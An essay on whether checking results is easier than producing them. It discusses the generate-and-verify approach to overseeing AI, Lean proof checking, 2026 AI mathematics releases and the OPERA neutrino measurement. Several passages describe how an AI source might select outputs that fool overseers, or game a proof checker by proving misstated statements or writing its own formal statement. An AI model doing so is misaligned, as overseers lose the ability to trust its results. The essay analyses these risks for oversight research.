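# Is verification easier than generation in empirical science, as it is in mathematics?

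## The oversight strategy and the asymmetry it relies on

Generate-and-verify is a strategy for overseeing capable AI systems in which the AI produces results and people or software check them before anyone relies on them. *Generation* means producing a candidate result, such as a proof, a hypothesis, a molecule or an experimental finding. *Verification* means establishing, to a stated error rate, whether the candidate is correct. The strategy relies on verification taking much less time and effort than generation, so that a few trusted checkers can oversee a large amount of untrusted work. Mathematics is the standard example. A mathematician may spend years finding a proof that another can read in a week, or that a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a formal proof) can verify in minutes. Experimental science may be different, because a claim about a drug or an alloy is a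 claim about the physical world, and checking it can take new data, repeated experiments or years of waiting.

The strategy is most appealing where the AI knows more than its overseers. Nobody has an answer key to an unsolved problem, and overseers who cannot do the work have no attempt of their own to compare with the AI's, but they may still recognise a correct answer when they see one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that generative AI's notorious unreliability is tolerable if checking is far easier than producing. Suppose one candidate in ten is right, and a check takes a hundredth of the effort of doing the work by hand. Ten checks then yield, on average, one good result for a tenth of the effort, plus the cost of running the AI. Easy checks also help in training, because a check can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns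 by trial and reward. For that reason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, counts the asymmetry among the most important ideas in AI.

### Factoring 8051

One slow way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051 is to divide it by each prime in turn. The first twenty-two primes fail, and the twenty-third, 83, goes into 8051 exactly 97 times. Anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

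A sharper solver notices that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), and has the factors immediately. So the advantage of checking over finding depends on the best known search method, and a new method can shrink it. For large numbers, nobody knows a general shortcut that runs on ordinary computers. Cook's example is the product of two 1000-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference.

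Computer scientists express the contrast with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short *certificate*, supplied with the answer, that lets a checker confirm it without repeating the search. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time test R(x, y) such that the answer for input x is "yes" exactly when some y passes the test, where the length of y is at most a polynomial in the length of x. For example, in the question "Does 8051 have a divisor between 2 and 89?", the number and the range are x, the certificate y is 83, and the test is a single division.

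Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem outright doesn't need the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Even if someone did, factoring might still be in P. The *verification-generation gap* is how much less work it takes to verify a result than to generate it. The gap is enormous for the factors of a large number, but it can be zero or negative for other tasks.

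### The case from everyday checking

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about how far this pattern extends beyond computer science. Paul Christiano relied on it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for pessimism. Yudkowsky had argued that people could not verify the contributions an advanced AI might make to alignment research. Christiano thought this fit poorly with practical experience in research and development, where he found verification "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

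When a reader asked for examples, Christiano said it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, easier to confirm that general relativity explains the known phenomena than to invent it, and easier to test a finished quantum computer than to build one. He also thought it easier to verify how the Large Hadron Collider supports a given claim than to design and build the collider.

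These examples are persuasive up to a point, but in most of them the checker relies on evidence or equipment that others have already produced. The known phenomena are on record. The collider exists, and the checker trusts its detectors; a checker who didn't trust them would need a second collider. Christiano himself made a similar qualification about machine learning, where judging a paper takes more data than the paper usually contains, and getting that data may require independent replications or inspecting the code.

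In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building an AI that does alignment research and having humans evaluate its output. The plan relies on the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation", which is one of his five reasons for optimism. He supports it with examples from formal problems, spectator sports (the crowd can tell who is winning without being able to play), smartphones and employee appraisals.

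Leike's most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, whereas four reviews at three hours each take 12. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. This is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5 per cent of them. Agreement also measures whether a second committee would repeat the decision, not whether the findings are true. Leike limits his conclusion, saying that the principle holds "at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS".

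He also lists cases where the principle fails. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Food supplements often lack the ingredients on the label, yet they stay on the market because a buyer would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out. The ingredient list is a simple empirical claim that costs the manufacturer nothing to print but takes a chemical assay to check.

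### Easier, easy, reliable

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to identify why he and Christiano disagree about most of this. His best guess was that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy. Wentworth thinks it is generally hard, and used the objects in his own house as examples. He argued that in-depth research on a randomly chosen object, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would usually reveal flaws that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no reason to fix these flaws because buyers do not know what to look for.

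One commenter objected that Wentworth had replaced the claim that verification is *easier* than generation with a different one. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator, the commenter argued, count against the original claim only if noticing them would take more effort than building a better refrigerator from scratch.

The protest is fair, because verification can be easier than generation without being easy. "Easier" compares the effort the two take, and both can take too much. For example, a check that takes ten years is easier than a discovery that took fifty. "Easy" means that the checker has the time and resources to do the check. For an overseer who could never have produced the result, verification is almost automatically easier than generation, so the only useful question is whether it is easy.

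Calling a check *reliable* is a further claim. A check is reliable if false results seldom pass it, even when they come from a source that may mislead. A referee who skims a paper for obvious blunders has an easy job, but will pass any fraud that avoids them. Factoring is a convenient example because it has all three properties. Multiplying the factors takes less work than finding them, it takes little work in absolute terms, and a wrong answer such as 83 × 96 = 8051 fails the check no matter who proposes it.

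Wentworth replied that his argument holds even if most important properties are easy to verify, as long as people's survival depends on one that is hard to verify.

### The program that halts

Wentworth had earlier criticized the comparison itself. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so an intuition drawn from NP problems rests on a biased sample. He wrote in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

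His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that finishes instead of running for ever. Generating one is trivial, since a single instruction to print a word will do. But verification is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program halts.

Several commenters objected that the two tasks deal with different objects. The generator chooses one simple program, while the verifier has to handle any program. A one-line program that prints a word is as trivial to verify as to write. The generator in the example also gives no evidence that its program halts. Someone who says that a program halts can also state how many steps it takes, and the checker can run it for that many steps to confirm the claim. The newsletter *Computer Things* gives this as the certificate for halting. The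 check may take very long, since the number of steps can be astronomically large, but it exists.

Another commenter suggested a cleaner example, with the same number as before, in which the sign of the gap depends on what is supplied with the claim. Someone multiplies 83 by 97 in private, hands over only 8051, and claims that it is the product of exactly two primes. Making the claim took one multiplication, but checking it requires factorising 8051, so the gap is negative. If the person also supplies the factors, checking takes one multiplication and a quick confirmation that both are prime, which is about as much work as making the claim.

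### Sending work back

The reply most relevant to oversight is that, in practice, an overseer doesn't have to judge every program. If an AI submits a program that halts only if some deep mathematical conjecture is true, the overseer can reject it and ask for one that plainly halts. The commenter who made this point compared it to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A customer who gets a pile 6.0000001 inches tall doesn't need precision instruments, because they can ask for a taller pile.

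This keeps the halting problem from defeating the strategy, but it means overseers must reject some correct work. Leike describes this drawback in his own version of the rule. Suppose an AI writes code that relies on a certain number being prime, and the AI is right but can give no evidence. A reviewing assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and the overseers reject the code, just as they would if the AI were lying. They then have to run slower code or do the task themselves.

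A stricter check makes the accepted results more reliable only if it reduces the pass rate of false candidates by a larger factor than the pass rate of true ones. Let p be the share of the AI's candidate results that are true, s the share of true candidates that pass the check, and f the share of false ones that pass. On average, overseers must check 1/(ps) candidates to accept one true result, and they accept (1 − p)f/(ps) false results alongside it. With p = 0.2, s = 0.5 and f = 0.01, that is 10 candidates and 0.08 false results for each true one. If the overseers demand so much more evidence that s falls to 0.05 while f stays the same, they must check 100 candidates and will accept 0.8 false results for each true one.

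In the discussion of his earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike said that accepting no bad work matters much more than accepting all the good work, since extra computing can make up for good work that is rejected. This is arithmetically correct as long as f is tiny and s is above zero. If nothing the AI could write down would satisfy a careful checker, s is zero and extra computing doesn't help. Leike discusses a case from biology that comes close to this. An AI predicts biological processes very well and designs a drug, but cannot explain why the drug works. People cannot tell whether the drug is safe without running human trials, and the trials would miss side effects that develop very slowly.

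In one of Wentworth's examples, he imagines reading a paper which claims that a protein called FoxO mediates inflammation during a kind of skull surgery. He could look for manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show whether the result is right. He offers this as evidence that most real-world problems lie outside NP. A commenter replied, with some justification, that the difficulty has little to do with NP, which classifies precisely stated computational problems. Choosing the best refrigerator for one's long-term values, another of Wentworth's examples, is not a precisely stated problem. The FoxO claim can perhaps be stated precisely enough, but the reader lacks the data needed to check it and cannot get that data by computing on the paper's text.

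### When the source selects for passing

The arithmetic above treats f, the rate at which false claims pass, as a fixed property of the check. Wentworth's reply to "try again" was that f may not be fixed. A source that wants to mislead will search for cases that fool the checker, and it can search again after each rejection. This can happen even if the source isn't malicious. One objection to Leike's proposal was that if developers select for research that looks promising to human reviewers, they also select for research that fools those reviewers.

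A participant in the same discussion illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look to a reviewer like promising alignment proposals, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. An AI that picks at random among the promising-looking documents will be right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Selecting further for documents that look promising does not help, because all of these already do.

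A reply pointed out that the same count applies to human authors, yet it is not true that nearly all their persuasive work is worthless. So the count does not determine f, but it does show that f depends on how the source produces its candidates as well as on how carefully the reviewer reads. A pass rate measured on honest mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for selected ones.

Defenders of the strategy answer that overseers will also have AI to help them find flaws. It is very hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security hole, but usually quite easy to confirm one that somebody points out, if necessary by breaking in through it. The hole is then a short certificate that the software is unsafe. Another commenter objected that finding and fixing one problem after another never shows that none are left. There is often no short certificate that software has no flaws,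 because that is a claim about every possible input.

Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If a missed error carried the death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied that if *including* an error carried the death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. Both are right, and together they imply that a fair comparison has to fix the standard of accuracy first. Without that standard, a measure of the effort of checking means little, because a reviewer could approve every paper with no effort.

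We therefore need to know two things about any claim, in mathematics or in the laboratory. The first is how much work it takes to check the claim relative to producing it. The second is how often false claims of its kind pass that check when they come from the source that will supply them. Checking proposed factors of 8051 takes one multiplication, and no false answer passes, whoever supplies the numbers. Reading the FoxO paper takes an afternoon, and nobody can quantify from the text alone how often false claims of that kind would pass.

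## How a mathematical proof is checked and what the check leaves out

A proof assistant makes checking a proof almost as mechanical as the multiplication that confirmed the factors of 8051. Lean, the proof assistant used in much of the AI mathematics of 2026, is both a programming language and a checker. Someone first writes the statement to be proved in Lean's formal language. A person or an AI then supplies a *proof term*, an object built from definitions and earlier theorems, and a small program called the *kernel* confirms that the term is a valid proof of the statement.

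### Three lines of Lean

Here is the claim that 8051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, together with its proof:

```
theorem composite_8051 :
    ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, rfl⟩
```

The first line names the theorem. The second is the statement that there exist (∃) natural numbers a and b such that a is greater than 1, and (∧) b is greater than 1, and their product is 8051. The third line is the proof.

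Every term in Lean has a *type*. The number 83 is a term of type Nat, the natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its terms are its proofs, so a false statement is a type with no terms. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) points out that the correspondence turns proving a theorem into a kind of programming task. The kernel works out the type of the term it receives and compares that type with the statement.

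A term of the right type for this theorem consists of two natural numbers and proofs of three facts about them. The kernel first checks that 83 and 97 are natural numbers, then that the next two entries are proofs that 1 < 83 and 1 < 97. Writing "by decide" makes Lean run a short procedure to build those two proofs, which the kernel then checks. The last entry, rfl (short for reflexivity), proves that a thing equals itself. It has the right type here only if 83 × 97 and 8051 are the same number, so the kernel does the multiplication. With 96 in place of 97, the product is 7968, the types don't match, and the proof fails.

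Most theorems cover infinitely many cases, and the kernel checks their proofs by the same method. A proof that n ≤ n + 1 for every natural number n is a function that takes any n and returns a proof for that n. The kernel verifies the claim for every n by checking the function's definition once, assuming only that n is a natural number, without running it on 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### Yes or no, overnight

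The verdict is binary because a term either has the stated type or doesn't. If the kernel runs out of time or memory, the proof doesn't count as accepted. The verdict is repeatable because the same file gives the same answer on any computer with the same version of Lean. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a proof assistant as a "sound, deterministic verifier", where "sound" means that it passes only what follows from its axioms.

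Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. An AI can guess wildly and the procedures that build terms can be full of bugs, because the kernel rejects a bad term wherever it came from. The kernel is also small enough that several other programmers have written their own versions from scratch, so a sceptic can run the same proof through several independent checkers.

Computers can check even enormous proofs quickly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long, and the next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed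 every step. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would take more than six months to read it.

A kernel also remains largely reliable when the source of the proofs, such as an AI, selects them for passing the check. The kernel rejects every invalid proof term, even if the AI submits a million of them, unless the AI finds a bug in the kernel.

### Kepler's spheres

Whether a proof is easy to check depends on how its author wrote it. One example is the proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs, data and results.

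The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but that they had run out of energy and could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

Twelve experts had spent years checking the proof and could say only that it was probably correct. Hales was not satisfied with that, and in 2003 he had started Flyspeck, a project to write out the whole proof so that two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, could check it. He expected the work to take about twenty person-years. The team finished on 10 August 2014, and Hales and 21 colleagues published an account of the project in 2017. The part of the machine check that needs the most computation, a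 large collection of inequalities, takes about 5,000 processor-hours, or roughly a week on thirty processors.

Checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture was much easier in 2014 than in 2003, relative to finding one. Refereeing the 1998 proof was a research project in its own right, while anyone with the Flyspeck files can check the formal version with a week of computing. But someone first had to formalise the proof, which took an effort comparable to finding it.

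Until recently, formalising a proof was normally slow work. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week to formalise. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, calls the work "excruciatingly tedious" and was struck that an AI company had published a formal proof on the same day as the ordinary one.

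### Navier–Stokes: 88 hours and 17 hours

OpenAI's proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, OpenAI announced that the answer is yes for a fluid that starts at rest and is subject to a smooth external force.

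An unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, with some 10,000 agents running at once in the successful group. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. At Barendregt and Wiedijk's rate, one person would need more than three years to formalize a 166-page manuscript, and this one is much harder than an undergraduate textbook.

OpenAI describes the model that found the proof as "significantly more capable" than Astra. So Astra wrote the certificate for a stronger model's result, and a kernel checked it without relying on either model. The oversight strategy worked here about as well as its supporters could hope.

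Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but found the manuscript very hard to read. According to the news site Acento, the institute's position was that the problem had apparently been solved but that its review would take time.

A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean proof with the written one. In a study of 6 October, described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, they found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem stands, but nobody has machine-checked the argument in the 166-page paper, and a mathematician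 who borrows a lemma from it can't rely on Lean's check.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 preprints on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They came from an internal evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the headline claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Another is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

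Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's repository as saying that about 42 per cent of the main results have a machine-checked Lean proof. A company representative had earlier said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

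OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from it. The company also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs in some and only updating a citation in one, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says an internal audit caught the sign error, while Infobae's November article, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

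In the first few days, 17 of the 722 (2.4 per cent) were withdrawn or revised. This is not an error rate, because some of the 17 needed only small corrections and few people had read the other 705. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part of the work that has no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found only one with a Lean proof.

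A kernel catches a sign error that invalidates a step, because the step will not have the required type. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. There is a strong case for that order, because OpenAI had a check that rejects such errors automatically. By publishing the unformalised papers alongside the verified ones, it left the checking to a few hundred specialists who had not asked for it.

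On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released its model's output for two of them. The third is a claim about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics and the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Outsiders can't check the proof while it is private, even if checking it would be much easier than producing it.

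### The statement at the top of the file

Suppose someone formalising the claim that 8051 is composite forgets to require that a and b be greater than 1. The statement becomes "there exist natural numbers a and b whose product is 8051", which can be proved by taking a = 1 and b = 8051. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the proof doesn't show that 8051 is composite. No kernel can check *statement fidelity*, which is whether a formal statement has the meaning intended in the informal original, because the original exists only in ordinary language and in people's heads.

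An AI has already answered a misstated question in this way. Paul Erdős asked which whole numbers are sums of powers of certain fixed bases. He stated the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a hypothesis, without which the problem follows quickly from a known result. Nobody noticed until late 2025. Then Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI made by the company Harmonic, on a Lean version without the hypothesis, and it returned a correct proof. The proof briefly seemed to solve a problem that had been open for decades, but the harder version that Erdős and his co-authors had originally posed was still unsolved.

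The Lean file in that case matched a published text, but the text was wrong. Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Division, for example, has to return a value for every input, so Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as 0. A statement that doesn't exclude zero can therefore be easy to prove, or false, for reasons unrelated to the intended problem.

Even a few of these slips can matter, because they can make a statement easy to prove. Let m be the share of formal statements in a collection that are easy because of a mistake, and let h be the share of the correctly stated problems that an AI can prove. If the AI proves all of the easy ones, then the fraction of its accepted proofs that are for faulty statements is m/(m + (1 − m)h). With m = 0.02 and h = 0.05, that is 29 per cent, even though every proof is valid. The fraction falls towards m as the AI improves.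 It also falls if people check the statements of solved problems before announcing them, which takes much less work than checking the whole collection.

Selection is a danger here too, because an AI rewarded for every accepted proof will tend to prove the faulty statements first. If the AI also writes the formal statement, as it may when it formalises its own paper, it has another way to pass the check without solving the problem.

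Checking that a formal statement matches the intended problem is usually far less work than checking the proof. Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so the reader needs to check only the statement and the definitions it uses. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and Lean's library has contained a version of it for years. For Navier–Stokes, the reader also has to confirm that the file defines a smooth force, finite energy and a solution as the Clay Institute does. A team can test the definitions by proving simple known facts from them, or write the statement twice, independently, and prove the two versions equivalent. These precautions make a mistake less likely, but somebody still has to judge what problem was intended.

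Understanding AI's article concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all of the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is right about the steps of the proof, but the programs don't check whether the statement being proved is the real problem. Soon after the release, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* noted that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that it was.

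Even a faithful statement of a problem may not be the version people cared about most. The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. OpenAI proved C and D, in which an outside force may act on the fluid. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that the equations break down even with no outside force, a stronger result. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

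### What the proof assumes

A kernel checks that a conclusion follows from axioms that people have chosen. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms beyond the basic rules of the language. One is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a mathematician pick an element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. Nearly all mathematicians accept it, but a few prefer proofs that avoid it.

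Anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file. If that axiom is "83 × 96 = 8051", the kernel will accept it, and every other statement becomes provable too because the axiom contradicts arithmetic. Added axioms are easy to catch, because one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If a proof uses no added axioms, the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Nobody can certify the standard axioms in the same way. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust their axioms because they have used them for a long time without finding a contradiction, which is a kind of empirical evidence. In practice, this is the smallest source of doubt about a checked proof. The choice of assumptions becomes a much larger one when a formal proof starts from premises about the physical world.

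### New to whom, and worth what?

On 1 August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. OpenAI also claimed that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts who read the document told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

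A proof assistant's kernel can accept a proof of a theorem that is already known, because the kernel has no access to the literature. The claim that a theorem is new covers everything mathematicians have ever written, so a single earlier paper refutes it, but no short certificate can confirm it. Novelty is the most like an empirical claim of all the claims that usually come with a published theorem, and checking it means searching the literature.

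Importance is harder still to check. Buzzard found only seven of his thirty manuscripts relevant. Several mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific. Checking proofs in Lean does not prevent people from producing large numbers of true theorems that nobody needs, and mathematicians were already short of time to read. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 47,127 entries in the mathematics listings of the main preprint server from January to August 2026, 33.5 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. The count was also 11.9 per cent higher than they estimated it would have been if mathematics had grown at the same rate as a weighted mix of other fields.

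Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. That difficulty matters a good deal to an overseer who hopes to use the proof's ideas or to spot where they would fail in a slightly different problem, but not to one who only needs to know whether the theorem holds.

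### A proof in ordinary prose

Most proofs are still written in prose, and a prose proof lacks part of what the kernel guarantees. It is an outline in which the author writes "it follows easily that" and leaves the reader to supply the missing steps. Checking is quick if the reader can easily supply them. Otherwise, the reader has to find a proof of the missing step, so checking it is no easier than proving it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on its model's attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledges that for arguments of this kind "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

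The verdict also stops being binary. After four years, the Kepler panel was 99 per cent certain of the proof. Shortly after Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent. The numbers are almost the same, but the doubts are about different things. The Kepler referees could not rule out a mistake somewhere in a huge body of calculation, and more checking would have reduced that doubt slowly. A Lean proof leaves almost no doubt about the steps, and the remaining doubt is mostly about a statement and a list of axioms that a few specialists can read.

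Nobody has a good general figure for how often false theorems get past referees, and it would be unwise to apply a figure for human authors to AI manuscripts. Referees rely on signals that accompany competent human work, such as a familiar strategy or an author with something to lose. A fluent AI can imitate the style of such work without the competence. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting such manuscripts is sensible for a busy referee, but it would also discard any correct proof that was badly written.

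Much of the asymmetry survives. An error in a prose proof usually has its own short certificate. Once somebody points out a wrong sign, for example, any specialist can confirm the error in minutes and trace its effects on the papers that depend on the proof. Everything needed for the check is on the page or in the works it cites, so a second reader can recheck the proof without collecting new data. When two readers disagree about a step, they can ask for more and more detail until the step is explicit enough for a kernel to check. Hales's team needed more than a decade to make a whole proof that explicit, and Astra needed 17 hours.

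## What an experimental claim asserts beyond its data

Two physicists can share every number an apparatus recorded and still disagree about the experiment, because its claim also depends on the state of the apparatus and on how the rest of the world works. They therefore cannot settle the matter just by spelling out every step, as mathematicians can.

In September 2011 a team of physicists made a claim of this kind about neutrinos, very light particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of them through the Earth's crust to the team's detector, OPERA, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 km away. Light would cover that distance in 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, although according to Einstein's theory of relativity nothing travels faster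 than light.

### From a clock reading to a law

The case that neutrinos can travel faster than light has five steps, each a stronger claim than the one before.

| Link | OPERA's version | What must hold | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | A clock gave each detection a time | The detector caught a neutrino from the beam, and the electronics worked | Test signals, or a second type of sensor |
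| Measured quantity | The flight took 60 nanoseconds less than light needs | The clocks agree, the distance is right, and the team knows the delay in every cable | Comparing the clocks, surveying the route and timing the cables again |
| Statistical effect | The early arrival is too large to be chance | The analysis describes the beam and the random errors correctly | More neutrinos, or shorter pulses |
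| Cause | The neutrinos' speed made them early | Nothing else shifted the times by 60 nanoseconds | A different detector, or a search for faults |
| General law | Neutrinos can break relativity's speed limit | The effect occurs elsewhere and at other energies | Other beams, or neutrinos from space |

The team was very careful about the second link. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) describes identical satellite receivers and atomic clocks at both ends, which the Swiss metrology institute calibrated to agree within about 2 nanoseconds. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm, which light crosses in less than a nanosecond.

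The third link required some inference. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses of 10,500 nanoseconds, and any proton in a pulse might have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected. So the team added up the time profiles of the pulses and looked for the shift that best matched them to the arrival times of more than 15,000 neutrinos. The team got the figure of 60 nanoseconds early from this fit, as no single reading showed a neutrino arriving early by that amount.

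At the last link, the OPERA team already had evidence against a simple version of the law, in which neutrinos travel at the same speed whatever their energy. Physicists had detected neutrinos from a star whose explosion became visible in 1987, and the speed of those neutrinos differed from that of light by less than two parts in a billion. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to exceed the speed of light by about 25 parts in a million. At that speed, the star's neutrinos would have reached the Earth roughly four years before its light, instead of a few hours before it. But the star's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so a law in which speed depends on energy could fit both results.

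### What one counterexample can do

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the principle that observations can refute a universal law but cannot prove it. One neutrino travelling faster than light would refute the law that nothing does, but a million neutrinos that obey the law would not prove it, because the next one might break it. In logical terms, the report of one F that is not G contradicts "all F are G", but no finite list of Fs that are G implies it.

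A short certificate can therefore show that a universal law is false, but no certificate can show that one is true. In mathematics, however, a kernel can check a claim about every number, such as n ≤ n + 1, from definitions alone. Physicists have no such definition of the neutrino, only the neutrinos they have detected and the theories they inferred from such observations.

A counterexample to a proposed law is itself an experimental claim. A report that one neutrino outran light, for example, depends on the first four links of the chain. Refutation is therefore harder than Popper's asymmetry makes it look, which matters to an overseer who might let an AI propose laws and then look for counterexamples to them. Popper knew this, and he did not think a few stray observations should overturn a theory. He asked for an effect that others could reproduce.

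### Eleven suspects

The physicist Pierre Duhem had explained the difficulty in 1906. A hypothesis rarely implies anything about an instrument's reading by itself. It does so only together with *auxiliary assumptions*, which are premises about the instruments, the materials and background theory. Let H be the hypothesis that neutrinos travel no faster than light, and O the prediction that OPERA will record no early arrivals. A₁ says that the two clocks agree, A₂ that the delay in the cable to the underground clock is what the team thinks it is, A₃ that the distance is right, and so on up to Aₙ. Then

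(H ∧ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O

If O turns out to be false, all that follows is

¬H ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ ¬A₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". At least one of the statements is false, and logic does not tell us which.

Duhem, quoted in Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from the symptoms because he cannot dissect the patient as a watchmaker can take apart a stopped watch and examine each wheel. The comparison is too pessimistic about apparatus, since a physicist can unplug a cable and test it separately. But that test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as the accuracy of the device that times the signal through the cable.

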